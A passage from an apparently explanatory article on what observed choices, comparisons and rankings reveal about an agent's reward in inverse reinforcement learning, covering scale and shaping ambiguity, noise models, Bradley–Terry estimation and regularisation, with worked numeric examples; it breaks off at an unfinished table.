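The programme also fixes the shape of the reward by convention. It gives B and C the same reward, although the person's moves fit rewards of (3, 1, 0) and (3, 2.9, 0) equally well. This doesn't affect the prediction that the person will move to A. But if A became uninhabitable, the inferred reward would give no reason to choose B over C, even for someone who liked B almost as much as A.

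### Watching the agent in many environments

An observer who can change the environment can replace some of these conventions with evidence. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of a psychologist who watches the same mouse in several mazes. They distinguish ambiguity caused by too few experiments from ambiguity about how to represent the reward, such as whether to count it in dollars or cents.

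Two state rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when one is a positive affine transformation of the other. Potential shaping adds no further freedom, because it keeps the reward a function of state alone only if the potential is constant.

Amin and Singh also showed how to recover everything else if the observer can set the transition probabilities freely. The observer compares two states by letting the agent either stay in one or switch to the other. A single environment can hold many such pairs, so the observer can find the best of d states with a knockout tournament that takes about log₂ d environments, and the worst with a second tournament.

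The observer then changes the environment so that the agent cannot leave the best or worst state. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery method, the agent in every other state can either stay there forever or accept a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise.

Suppose the rewards for the three towns are (3, 1, 0), and we set A at 1 and C at 0. A person in B accepts a 50 per cent chance of A but refuses a 25 per cent chance, so B's value lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further environment halves the interval, and after ten, the interval around the true value of 1/3 is less than a thousandth wide. With rewards of (3, 2.9, 0), the search would converge on about 0.967. The observer can run the search for all states at once, so the number of environments needed for accuracy ε grows only with log(d/ε). For agents that choose noisily, Cao and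 colleagues showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough.

Real observers have less control over the environment. In Amin and Singh's simulations, the observer could only build walls on a grid of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They first tried Ng and Russell's programme on each of 100 random mazes separately, with ten values of λ. Even the best combination of maze and λ had an average error of more than 5 on the worst-estimated square. Choosing further mazes to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible was effective. However, the simulation supplied the scale, because the programme capped rewards at 10, the true value of the largest reward.

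Sometimes the observer has no control over the environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an assistant that must act for a person in whatever tasks arrive, and sees the person's solution only after a serious mistake. The paper's algorithm limits the number of such mistakes to the order of d² log(d/ε), where ε is the loss the person will tolerate. It need not identify the reward, because if the same task keeps returning, the assistant can keep copying the first demonstration and learn nothing more about the reward.

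### Why the scale stays free

Each observation of optimal behaviour shows only that one expected return is at least as large as another, and multiplying the reward by a positive constant preserves that ordering in every environment.

The cone gives a geometric version of this argument. Each inequality in Ng and Russell's condition restricts the reward to one side of a plane through the zero reward. A new environment adds more planes through that point, so the remaining rewards still form a cone. Experiments can narrow it until only the rewards aR + c with a ≥ 0 are left. They can't exclude a = 0, where the reward is constant, so Amin and Singh require their method to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

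Amin and colleagues recover the scale of a person's reward in their 2017 paper by adding a known reward to it. They write the person's reward as θ, give each task a known reward T, and assume that the person maximises θ + T. Two candidates for θ then lead to the same behaviour in all tasks only if they differ by a constant. Doubling θ can now change the behaviour, because 2θ + T is not generally a multiple of θ + T.

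To measure θ, an experimenter can choose a reference state and set its reward to zero. In every other state, the person can either stay or go to the reference state, and stays if θ(s) + T(s) is positive, where T(s) is the reward added in state s and a charge counts as negative. Suppose town C is the reference and θ is 3 for living in A. The person will stay in A if the yearly charge for living there is 2.9, but will move to C if it is 3.1. If θ were 6, they would stay until the charge passed 6. Adjusting the charges for all states at once locates θ to within ε after about log(1/ε) demonstrations, however many states there are.

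Geometrically, the known reward shifts the cuts so that they no longer all pass through the zero reward. The method depends on the person counting the charge at face value. If they instead maximise θ + wT for some unknown positive weight w, they leave A when the charge passes 3/w. The experiment then gives θ/w, the person's reward in units of the charge. A person with θ = 6 and w = 2 would leave at the same charge as one with θ = 3 and w = 1, and no further task of this kind could tell them apart.

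## Noisy choice: reward and temperature enter as a product

An observer who sees only optimal choices learns which option is best, but not by how much. Most people don't always choose the best option. A commuter who usually takes the connecting route may take the direct train on some mornings. If people make large mistakes less often than small ones, the share of those mornings is evidence of how much worse the direct train is. But the observer can learn only the relative sizes of differences in value, because a small difference with careful choices produces the same record as a large difference with careless ones.

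### Two models of noisy choice

A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its optimal Q-value, Q*:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)).

If the inverse temperature β is close to zero, the agent takes all actions about equally often, and if β is very high, it almost always takes the best one. Dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm gives

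log[π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = β(Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a over b. It is 0 for an even split, about 1 for a 73–27 split, and about 2 for an 88–12 split. The commuter's connecting route is better than the direct train by 6.1. If β is 0.2, the log-odds are 1.22 and the commuter takes the connecting route on 77 per cent of mornings.

Q* gives the value of each action assuming the agent makes no mistakes afterwards. The maximum causal entropy policy, which Brian Ziebart introduced, drops this assumption. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes an agent that maximises its return plus a bonus for randomising between actions, so that an observer can treat its worse choices as random mistakes. The bonus is the entropy of the choice, −Σ π log π, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all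 are equally likely. "Causal" means that the entropy of each choice is conditioned only on what the agent knows at the time, so the agent gets no bonus for chance events such as a missed connection.

If the bonus has weight 1/β, the best policy is π(a|s) = exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))), where Q and V solve the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S')] and V(s) = (1/β) log Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)).

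The soft value V(s) equals the Q-value when there is only one action, and is higher than the best Q-value when there are several. Suppose two identical trains are waiting at the interchange whenever the commuter arrives. With β = 0.2, the second train adds (1/0.2) × log 2, or about 3.5, to the value of the interchange. After discounting, this increase is worth 3.1 and raises the share of mornings on the connecting route from 77 to 86 per cent. The second train would not change a Boltzmann-rational commuter's choice of route. The two models agree when a choice has no effect on later steps.

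Economists derive the second model differently, through dynamic discrete choice. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) explains that each option's value includes a random shock that the agent sees and the analyst does not, and that the agent always picks the option with the highest total value. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the maximum causal entropy policy, and 1/β measures the spread of the shocks. The commuter who takes the direct train may have been careless, or may have seen rain at the interchange that the analyst didn't. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel models, warns that two methods can produce the same policy while giving different meanings to the reward and the shocks.

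### What a noisy policy reveals if β is known

If someone never left town A or town B, their choices would not show how much value they would lose by leaving either one. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 leaves A in 6 per cent of years and B in 27 per cent. At this β, the log-odds of staying equal the value lost by leaving, so the observer can infer a loss of 2.8 for A and 1 for B.

Cao and colleagues worked out everything that such a record leaves open for the maximum causal entropy policy, assuming that the observer knows β, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state. They proved that exactly one reward has π as its policy and v as its soft value function:

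R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S')].

One half of the proof shows that only the reward given by the formula can produce both the policy π and its value function v. Any such reward R satisfies log π(a|s) = β(Q(s, a) − v(s)), where Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[v(S')]. Substituting this expression for Q into the first equation and solving for R gives the formula.

For the other half, we start with the reward in the formula and check that its value function is v. The formula makes R(s, a) + γE[v(S')] equal to (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting this into the soft Bellman equation gives

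(1/β) log Σ_a π(a|s) exp(βv(s)) = v(s),

which is true because the probabilities sum to 1. So v is a solution. Suppose V is a solution too, and let g = β(V − v). The equation for V then becomes

exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γE[g(S')]).

The right-hand side is an average of terms that are each at least exp(γ min g). So in the state where g is smallest, min g ≥ γ min g, and since γ is less than 1, min g cannot be negative. By the same argument in the state where g is largest, max g cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the policy is π.

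Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and m actions, the reward has nm numbers. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy provides only n(m − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free, one for the value of each state. In the example with two towns, the reward has four numbers and the policy provides two, so the observer can choose any values for A and B and find a reward that fits.

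The free part of the formula, v(s) − γE[v(S')], is potential shaping with Φ = −v. The simplest choice is v = 0, which makes the reward (1/β) log π. Van der Laan and colleagues use the logarithm of the policy as a substitute for the unknown reward. This substitute gives the wrong value for almost every state, but the correct difference between the values of two policies that start from the same state, because shaping cancels in the difference.

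Skalse and colleagues proved the corresponding result for rewards that may also depend on the next state. If β is known, either noisy policy identifies the reward up to potential shaping and changes that preserve the expected reward of each action. For the Boltzmann-rational policy, this is because the log-odds determine every difference between Q-values in the same state. Two rewards with the same policy therefore have Q-functions that differ only by a function of the state, which is the effect of shaping. The remaining ambiguity no longer includes positive scaling. At β = 1, doubling the rewards of the person in town A would raise the log-odds of staying from 2.8 to 5.6, and they would leave in 0.4 per cent of years instead of 6.

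Econometricians knew most of this earlier. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* credits Magnac and Thesmar with establishing the ambiguity for dynamic discrete choice in 2002.

Recent work has extended the result to other agents and environments. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) covers hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after t steps the weight 1/(1 + ct) and fits human choices better than a constant factor γ does. Hyperbolic discounters can change their minds. In one of the paper's examples, with c = 1, joining a gym costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit one step later is 30. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. Exercising is then worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they leave without doing it.

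A "naïve" agent joins and then goes home, while a "sophisticated" one foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate defined noisy versions of both and showed that, in environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, behaviour identifies the reward up to an adjusted form of potential shaping. Unlike the original form, the adjusted one can change which policies are optimal under exponential discounting. In nearly all such environments, some rewards that fit the behaviour equally well have different optimal policies under exponential discounting, unless γ matches the person's own discounting over the first step. So even an observer who knows β may be unable to work out what the gym member would do if they discounted consistently.

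*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) moved from finite lists of states and actions to general spaces, which include continuous quantities such as a car's position and speed. It proved that, for a process with a fixed number of steps, two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and changes to steps that have probability zero. Like the earlier theorems, this one holds the temperature fixed.

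### Reward and β as a product

If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is free again. Multiplying the soft Bellman equation by β gives

βQ(s, a) = E[βR(s, a, S') + γ log Σ_b exp(βQ(S', b))].

The reward and β appear in this equation only as the product βR, and the policy depends only on βQ. Replacing R with kR and β with β/k, for any k > 0, leaves βR unchanged. Since the equation has only one solution, βQ and the policy are unchanged too. In the agent's objective, the same replacement multiplies both the return and the entropy bonus by k, so the best policy stays the same.

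Multiplying the reward by k multiplies every return by k, and so multiplies Q* by k. If β is also divided by k, the exponent in the Boltzmann-rational policy becomes (β/k) × kQ* = βQ*, so the policy doesn't change. The same cancellation occurs with hyperbolic discounting, because the returns are also weighted sums of rewards.

A noisy policy with unknown β therefore identifies the reward up to positive scaling, potential shaping and changes that keep each action's expected reward the same. These are exactly the changes that preserve an agent's ranking of all policies in the environment. So an observer who models the noise correctly can learn as much about the reward from noisy choices as from a complete ranking of policies.

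The commuter's choices fit all of these descriptions:

| Unit of reward | Advantage of the connecting route | β | Product | Share of mornings on the connecting route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.102 | 12 | 1.22 | 77% |
| One minute | 6.1 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 77% |
| One second | 366 | 0.0033 | 1.22 | 77% |

Log-odds have no unit, so β must have the unit 1/reward. The commuter's β is 0.2 per minute, or equally 12 per hour, and the number 0.2 does not specify β without its unit. An analyst therefore cannot know β before choosing a unit of reward, and cannot reuse a value of β from an earlier experiment unless both studies measure reward in the same unit.

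The three rows here describe one commuter in three units, because the reward is an amount of time. When the reward is a person's unknown strength of preference, a factor of k could instead be a real difference between people. One person might care twice as much as another and choose half as carefully. The equations are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from people's choices whether k reflects a change of unit or a difference between people.

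*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) states the result in terms of the scale of the shocks, τ. Behaviour identifies the ratio of the reward to τ, but choices alone do not identify τ when it is unknown. Many theoretical results avoid the problem by assuming that the analyst knows the temperature. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this assumption when studying how well an inferred reward works in a new setting. It acknowledges that demonstrations from different experts or institutions may have different noise levels, and that a wrong temperature may affect both the reward and later performance.

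It proposes learning the temperature jointly with the reward as one remedy for future work. A joint fit to the same choices cannot determine both without a further restriction, because every pair (kR, β/k) fits equally well. A program would still return an answer. For example, if it penalises large rewards but not large values of β, it can keep shrinking the reward and raising β with no loss of fit until it reaches a limit set by its designer.

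### Setting β to 1

A more common solution is to set β = 1. Van der Laan and colleagues do this explicitly because the data do not separately identify reward and temperature, and they interpret all rewards and values in the resulting units. A difference of one unit in value then makes one action e (about 2.7) times as likely as another, so an agent with two actions chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time.

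In other methods, the choice of unit is harder to see. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning originally assumed that the probability of a course of events is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of the chance events in it. This rule has no explicit temperature, but Cao and colleagues point out that it implicitly sets the temperature to 1 and also treats the demonstrator as if they ignored the future. By their first theorem, the second assumption amounts to choosing a constant v, one of the many choices that fit.

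Gleave and Toyer derive the newer causal version without assuming a reward. They look for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's expected total of each feature, such as minutes of travel or number of changes. The standard method for such problems gives each matching condition a number called a Lagrange multiplier, and these multipliers are the weights of a reward function. Each one measures how fast the highest attainable entropy would change if the required total of that feature changed, so the reward is in units of entropy. Giving entropy a weight of 1/β instead of 1 would divide every multiplier by β and leave the policy unchanged.

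Setting β = 1 is harmless when only the ratios within one person's reward matter. For example, transport researchers often calculate the value of time, the amount of money a traveller would pay to save an hour, by dividing the weight on time by the weight on cost. Both weights contain the same unknown factor, so it cancels. The ratio can still be wrong for other reasons. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that an inferred reward can absorb the effects of circumstances the model omits, such as travellers' beliefs or constraints.

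Conventions that remove shaping usually don't set the scale either. Van der Laan and colleagues fix the average reward in each state under a reference policy, for example by giving an outside option a reward of zero. Multiplying the reward by k leaves that zero unchanged. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses sparsity and low-rank assumptions to choose among the rewards that fit a policy. Sparsity means most entries are zero, and low rank means a table of rewards has a simple structure. Scaling changes neither the number of zeros nor the rank, so these assumptions can help choose a potential but not the scale.

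### More environments

Behaviour in a second environment can remove the ambiguity due to shaping. Suppose the same agent, or two agents with the same reward, act in two environments that differ in their transition probabilities or discount factors. Cao and colleagues apply their formula to both and set the two expressions for the reward equal:

(1/β) log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(S')] = (1/β) log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(S')].

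This gives nm equations, one for each state-action pair, for 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues call the environments value-distinguishing if their shaping terms can be equal in every state and for every action only when at least one of the two potentials is constant. They proved that the two policies from such a pair identify the reward up to an added constant. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

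For example, suppose the person in town A or B must now apply to move, and the reward depends only on the town and on whether they apply. When every application succeeds, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 applies to leave B in 27 per cent of years under both the original reward and its shaped version. When only half succeed, they apply in 13 per cent of years under the original reward and in 52 per cent under the shaped version, which gives them 2.5 for each application, successful or not. An observer who sees the person's choices at both success rates can therefore reject one of the two rewards.

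The example assumes that the reward is the same whether or not the application succeeds. If the reward can depend on the next state, shaping adjusts to the outcome and doesn't change behaviour in either market, so an observer would need to see behaviour under a different discount factor.

A deadline can help identify the reward, just as a second environment can. The future matters less near the deadline, so changes in choices over time help separate immediate rewards from future ones. Cao and colleagues extended a result by Kim and colleagues to show that behaviour before a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time, the observer knows the reward for each final state, and different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently varied amounts of time in each state.

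None of this determines the scale if β is unknown. If the equation for the two environments is multiplied by k, then kv₁ and kv₂ solve it with k/β in place of 1/β, and the reward is kR. More environments add equations of the same form, and the same k works in all of them. In the housing example, doubling the original reward and halving β gives 27 and 13 per cent again. If the person is more careless in one environment than in another, the observer has several values of β to estimate, and dividing all of them by k still compensates for multiplying the reward by k. The deadline result also leaves the scale undetermined if the final rewards are all zero. Known final rewards that differ between states can determine it, because they are already on the reward scale, like the known charges in Amin and colleagues' experiment.

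Cao and colleagues needed fewer environments than Amin and Singh did for an optimal agent, because their agent's choices were noisy. They also appeared to recover the scale, but only because they assumed that β is known. Without that assumption, both methods leave the same set of possible rewards, aR + c.

### Estimating reward and temperature together in games

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) try to estimate the reward and the temperature together. They study quantal response equilibria of zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such an equilibrium, each player responds noisily to the other's choice probabilities, following the Boltzmann formula with temperature τ = 1/β. Virk and colleagues note that one cannot distinguish a highly rational player in a low-stakes game from a highly irrational player in a high-stakes game.

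They assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of known features, with a list of unknown weights θ. Taking the log-odds of each action against a reference action gives a set of linear equations,

Xθ = τy,

where y contains the log-odds and X contains the differences in features, averaged over the opponent's choices. If θ and τ solve the equations, so do kθ and kτ. To choose one solution, Virk and colleagues assume that they know the norm of θ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. With this constraint, they proved that the choices identify both θ and τ exactly when two conditions hold.

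The rank condition requires that any change in the weights changes at least one payoff difference in X. If it fails, the observer can only find a set of possible answers. The non-uniformity condition requires that the players do not choose all their actions equally often. Uniform choices make y zero, so they provide no information about the temperature.

The estimation method first uses ordinary least squares to estimate θ/τ, the only quantity identifiable from the choices. It then rescales this weight vector to the assumed norm C, and the scaling factor is the estimate of τ.

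Virk and colleagues compared this with a method that assumes a temperature. They simulated games with ten actions per player and five features, using a true norm of 1, a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 observed plays, and averaged the results over 50 runs. An analyst who assumes half the true temperature should recover weights of half the true size, an error of 0.5 even with perfect data. Assuming double the temperature should give an error of 1. The errors that they found are close to these predictions:

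| Method | Error expected from wrong scale alone | Average error found |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes τ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Assumes τ = 2, the true value | 0 | 0.14 |
| Assumes τ = 4 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Estimates τ, given the true norm | 0 | 0.12 |

As Virk and colleagues claim, the last row shows that their method does nearly as well as one given the temperature, but the simulation gave their method the true norm of the reward. Once the choices have revealed the ratio between the reward's norm and the temperature, either one determines the other, so the method replaces one assumption about scale with another.

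Virk and colleagues tested their method with assumed norms from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, in games with 20 actions per player and eight features. The true norm was 5 and the true temperature 2. The relative sizes of the weights remained accurate throughout, while the estimated temperature rose in proportion to the assumed norm. An analyst who assumed a norm of 50 would therefore report a temperature of about 20, and the model would fit the observed play just as well. Virk and colleagues argue that the relative weights are often enough for modelling behaviour. They are right about predictions for the same players at the same noise level, but comparing the stakes of different players requires an independent reason to believe the assumed norm.

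### Ana and Ben

In the simplest case, two people, Ana and Ben, each choose many times between options X and Y, and no choice affects any later one. Ana picks X 88 per cent of the time, so her log-odds in favour of X are 2. Ben picks Y 73 per cent of the time, so his log-odds in favour of Y are 1. For each person, the log-odds equal β times the reward gap, which is the reward of their preferred option minus that of the other.

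| If the person's β is | Ana's gap in favour of X | Ben's gap in favour of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Ana and Ben can be in different rows. If both have a β of 1, Ana's preference is twice as strong as Ben's. If Ana's β is 4 and Ben's is 1, her gap is 0.5 and his is 1, so his preference is twice as strong. Ana would then choose carefully but care only mildly about the outcome. More choices between X and Y would make the figures of 88 and 73 per cent more precise, but would not show which account is correct.

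A third option would provide more information about each person separately. If Ana also chose X over Z with log-odds of 4, her reward gap between X and Z would be twice her gap between X and Y, for any β that was the same in both choices. Ben's choices could establish similar ratios for him. But someone who had to pick X or Y for both of them would want to know the ratio of Ana's gap to Ben's. That ratio is 2 × (Ben's β / Ana's β), and their choices determine the factor of 2 but not the ratio of the βs.

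## What comparisons, rankings and ratings reveal

A record of behaviour contains only the choices a person happened to face. A researcher can also describe two options and ask which is better, or ask for a ranking or a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers of language models collect many comparisons of responses from people, fit a reward model to them, and train the language model to produce responses with a high reward. Well-chosen questions can remove the ambiguity due to shaping, but the scale still depends on what the analyst assumes about how people make mistakes or use numbers.

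### The Bradley–Terry model

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the standard model of comparisons to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 gave each player in a tournament a playing strength. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised the model in 1952. A player of strength w₁ beats one of strength w₂ with probability w₁/(w₁ + w₂), so a player who is three times as strong wins three games in four. If the options are courses of events ζ₁ and ζ₂ with returns G, we can set each strength to exp(βG):

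P(ζ₂ preferred to ζ₁) = exp(βG(ζ₂)) / (exp(βG(ζ₁)) + exp(βG(ζ₂))).

The log-odds of preferring ζ₂ are therefore β(G(ζ₂) − G(ζ₁)). This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with returns in place of Q-values. Suppose the commuter compares journeys with a β of 0.1 per minute. They prefer a caught connection (a return of −28.5) to the direct train (−40) 76 per cent of the time, and the direct train to a missed connection (−55.5) 82 per cent of the time.

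Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited answers of this kind reveal if β is known. The researcher can compare every whole journey with one reference journey. Dividing the log-odds by β gives the difference between each journey's return and the reference's. The reference's own return remains unknown, so the returns are known only up to an added constant. This leaves undetermined only shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of steps that the person could never reach. Lotteries leave these undetermined too, along with the scale. If β is unknown, comparisons also leave the scale undetermined, so they reveal exactly as much as lotteries.

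Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons identify only differences in reward. Annotators of language model outputs usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so an analyst could add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing which responses the model predicts annotators will prefer. If a poem and a proof written for different prompts receive rewards of 5 and 3, those rewards do not show that the poem is the better response to its prompt.

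Comparisons of fragments reveal more than comparisons of whole journeys. A fragment is a finite piece of a course of events, possibly a single step or no step at all. The empty fragment has a return of zero. If P is the probability of preferring a single step to the empty fragment, then

R(s, a, s') = (1/β) log[P / (1 − P)].

With β known, this gives the reward of every possible step, so neither shaping nor a constant remains free.

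The result assumes that people judge a fragment only by the rewards inside it. Suppose a researcher asks the commuter to compare two 15-minute rides to the interchange, one arriving in time for the train and one too late. If the reward is minus the minutes, both rides have a return of −15 and the answers should split evenly. But most people would also consider the rest of the journey, which makes the late arrival worse by 0.9 × (45 − 15) = 27. A commuter who did so would prefer the punctual ride 94 per cent of the time. The shaped reward that moves the whole penalty to the missed train also separates the rides by 27, so an analyst who relied on the theorem would infer that reward instead of the true one.

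A person can also rank several options at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks a first option by the Boltzmann formula, then picks from the rest in the same way, and so on. Suppose the diner at the canteen has rewards of 3 for soup, 1 for salad and 0 for a sandwich. With β = 1, soup comes first with probability 0.84, and salad then beats the sandwich with probability 0.73, so this ranking has a probability of 0.62. Rewards of 6, 2 and 0 with β = 0.5 give the same probability. Each choice in the ranking depends only on β multiplied by the rewards, so rankings cannot determine the reward scale when β is unknown.

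### Why mistakes are informative

A person who never makes mistakes always prefers the option with the higher return, so their answers reveal only the order of the returns. Skalse and colleagues proved two bounds on how much the reward R can change without changing the order of all fragments. Multiplying R by any c > 0 always preserves the order. Apart from changes to the rewards of impossible steps, every change that preserves the order replaces R with m(R), where m is an increasing function with m(0) = 0. Which nonlinear functions m preserve the order depends on the environment.

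For the diner, only the scale of the reward remains undetermined. We can ask whether they would rather have soup once or salad on several days in a row. They prefer soup to three days of salad, but four days of salad to soup. With γ = 0.9, this means that the reward for soup is between 2.71 and 3.44 times the reward for salad. Menus that mix salads and sandwiches have returns in between, so with enough questions we can find the ratio of 3 as precisely as we like.

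The commuter's world has fewer combinations. The commuter who minds only the minutes and the one who hates platforms rank every possible fragment in the same order, so noise-free comparisons can't distinguish them. Yet they choose different trains when one connection in three fails. Skalse and colleagues warn that when outcomes depend on chance, noise-free comparisons can be too ambiguous even to find an optimal policy.

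If the person compares only whole journeys, without noise, then every reward of the form c(R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)) fits the comparisons, where c > 0 and Φ has the same value in all starting states. Skalse and colleagues showed that in some environments increasing functions of R also fit, but they did not determine the full set of rewards that do.

Mistakes make the two commuters easy to distinguish. With β = 0.1, the first prefers the direct train to a missed connection 82 per cent of the time, and the second does so 95 per cent of the time. Even if β is unknown, the ratios between log-odds differ between the commuters. The gap between the direct train and a missed connection is 1.3 times the gap between a caught connection and the direct train for the first commuter, and 2.5 times for the second. As with noisy behaviour, the rate of mistakes measures the size of the gap. A perfect judge would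 give the same answer whether the gap was a minute or an hour.

The accuracy of this measurement depends on the assumed relationship between gaps and mistakes. If people gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time regardless of the gap, their answers would be noisy but would still reveal only the order. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model is a less extreme alternative to the Bradley–Terry model, and uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic. Suppose someone prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C equally often. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that they prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time, and Thurstone's predicts 89 per cent, so it would take a lot of data to tell which is right. For strong preferences, however, the models imply quite different gaps. The gap for a 99.9 per cent preference is 6.9 times the gap for a 73 per cent preference in the Bradley–Terry model, but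 only 5.0 times in Thurstone's.

Song, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates*, do not assume a particular noise distribution, so the comparisons determine the items' scores only up to shift and scale. They set the scale by giving a weight of 1 to a measured quantity that also affects the outcome. This quantity must vary in a way that makes some contests close. In one of their examples that condition fails because the quantity always outweighs both the noise and the difference in scores. It therefore determines every outcome, and shrinking the scores would not change any of them.

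*Sign-SZPO* (2025) needs no formula for the noise because it uses comparisons only to estimate which of two policies has the higher value. This is enough to improve a policy, but not to measure the improvement.

### A person who never contradicts themselves

Suppose someone prefers X to Y all ten times they are asked. If β = 1 and X's reward exceeds Y's by d, the log-likelihood of these answers under the model is −10 log(1 + exp(−d)).

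| Gap d | Probability of preferring X in one question | Probability of ten out of ten | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 28.1% | −1.27 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 93.5% | −0.067 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.95% | −0.00045 |

If every answer favours the same one of two options, the log-likelihood keeps rising towards zero as the reward gap between them grows, but never reaches it, so no finite gap fits best. The same happens with many options if some reward agrees with every answer, because each doubling of that reward makes every answer more probable. Statisticians call such data separable.

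Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, explains a condition that Lester Ford published in 1957. Finite Bradley–Terry estimates exist only if every group of options both wins and loses at least once against options outside the group. Comparisons made by a person with a perfectly consistent ranking fail this condition, because the person's favourite never loses.

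Analysts usually get a finite estimate by penalising large rewards (regularisation), as Ng and Russell's programme does. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared rewards, the fitted gap for the ten answers above is 1.6 if λ is 1, 3.4 if λ is 0.1, and 5.2 if λ is 0.01. Glickman suggests instead adding δ imaginary wins for each side, which makes the fitted gap log((10 + δ)/δ). To choose δ, the analyst decides how probable a second win should be after a single observed win. A probability of 75 per cent gives δ = 0.5 and a gap of 3.0, and 99 per cent gives δ = 1/98 and a gap of 6.9.

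The estimated gap also depends on the length of the interview. With δ = 0.5, a thousand consistent answers give a gap of 7.6 instead of 3.0. Two people with the same preferences could therefore appear to differ greatly in strength of feeling because one answered more questions.

Stopping the fit early has a similar effect to a penalty. If a program starts with a gap of zero and repeatedly raises it by a tenth of the slope of the log-likelihood, the gap reaches about 2.3 after 10 steps, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) observes that the strength of the regularisation largely determines the size of the estimate when the answers are separable.

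Task performance may not determine the choice of scale either. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) fits the Bradley–Terry model to perfectly ordered comparisons, with a penalty on squared utilities. Performance was stable across all tested penalties at or below a certain strength. Weaker penalties produce larger utilities from the same comparisons, so the stable performance gave no reason to prefer one of these scales to another.

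If β is finite, a person will eventually contradict themselves, which makes the estimate finite even without a penalty. With β = 1, the first contradiction takes about 8 questions on average for a gap of 2, about 150 for a gap of 5, and about 22,000 for a gap of 10. Ten consistent answers are evidence against a gap below 1, but they hardly distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 50. Short surveys therefore provide the least information about the size of people's strongest preferences.

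### Differences that people overlook

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same β for all of a person's answers. In Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, it can vary from question to question. Anyone can see that a reply is rude, but it takes effort to find a factual error in a fluent one. Xing writes the log-odds of preferring i to j as

ℓᵢⱼ = ηᵢⱼ + βᵢⱼ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ).

Here R is the reward the person would assign after full consideration, and βᵢⱼ measures how much attention they pay to the difference in reward between options i and j. The default ηᵢⱼ is a tendency to pick one option regardless of its reward, perhaps because it comes first or looks familiar. An even split in choices can mean that the two options are equally good or that people missed the difference between them.

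Xing proved that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. For any rewards v and attention levels βᵢⱼ, the defaults ηᵢⱼ = ℓᵢⱼ − βᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ) reproduce the probabilities exactly. Even if all defaults are zero, the probabilities reveal only the order of the rewards, because any rewards that agree with the majority answer in every pair fit with attention levels βᵢⱼ = ℓᵢⱼ/(vᵢ − vⱼ).

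For example, suppose a diner's log-odds are 2 for choosing soup over salad, 1 for salad over a sandwich, and 3 for soup over a sandwich. All three accounts in this table fit those log-odds perfectly. The last two columns list the pairs in the same order.

| Account | Rewards for soup, salad, sandwich | Attention | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
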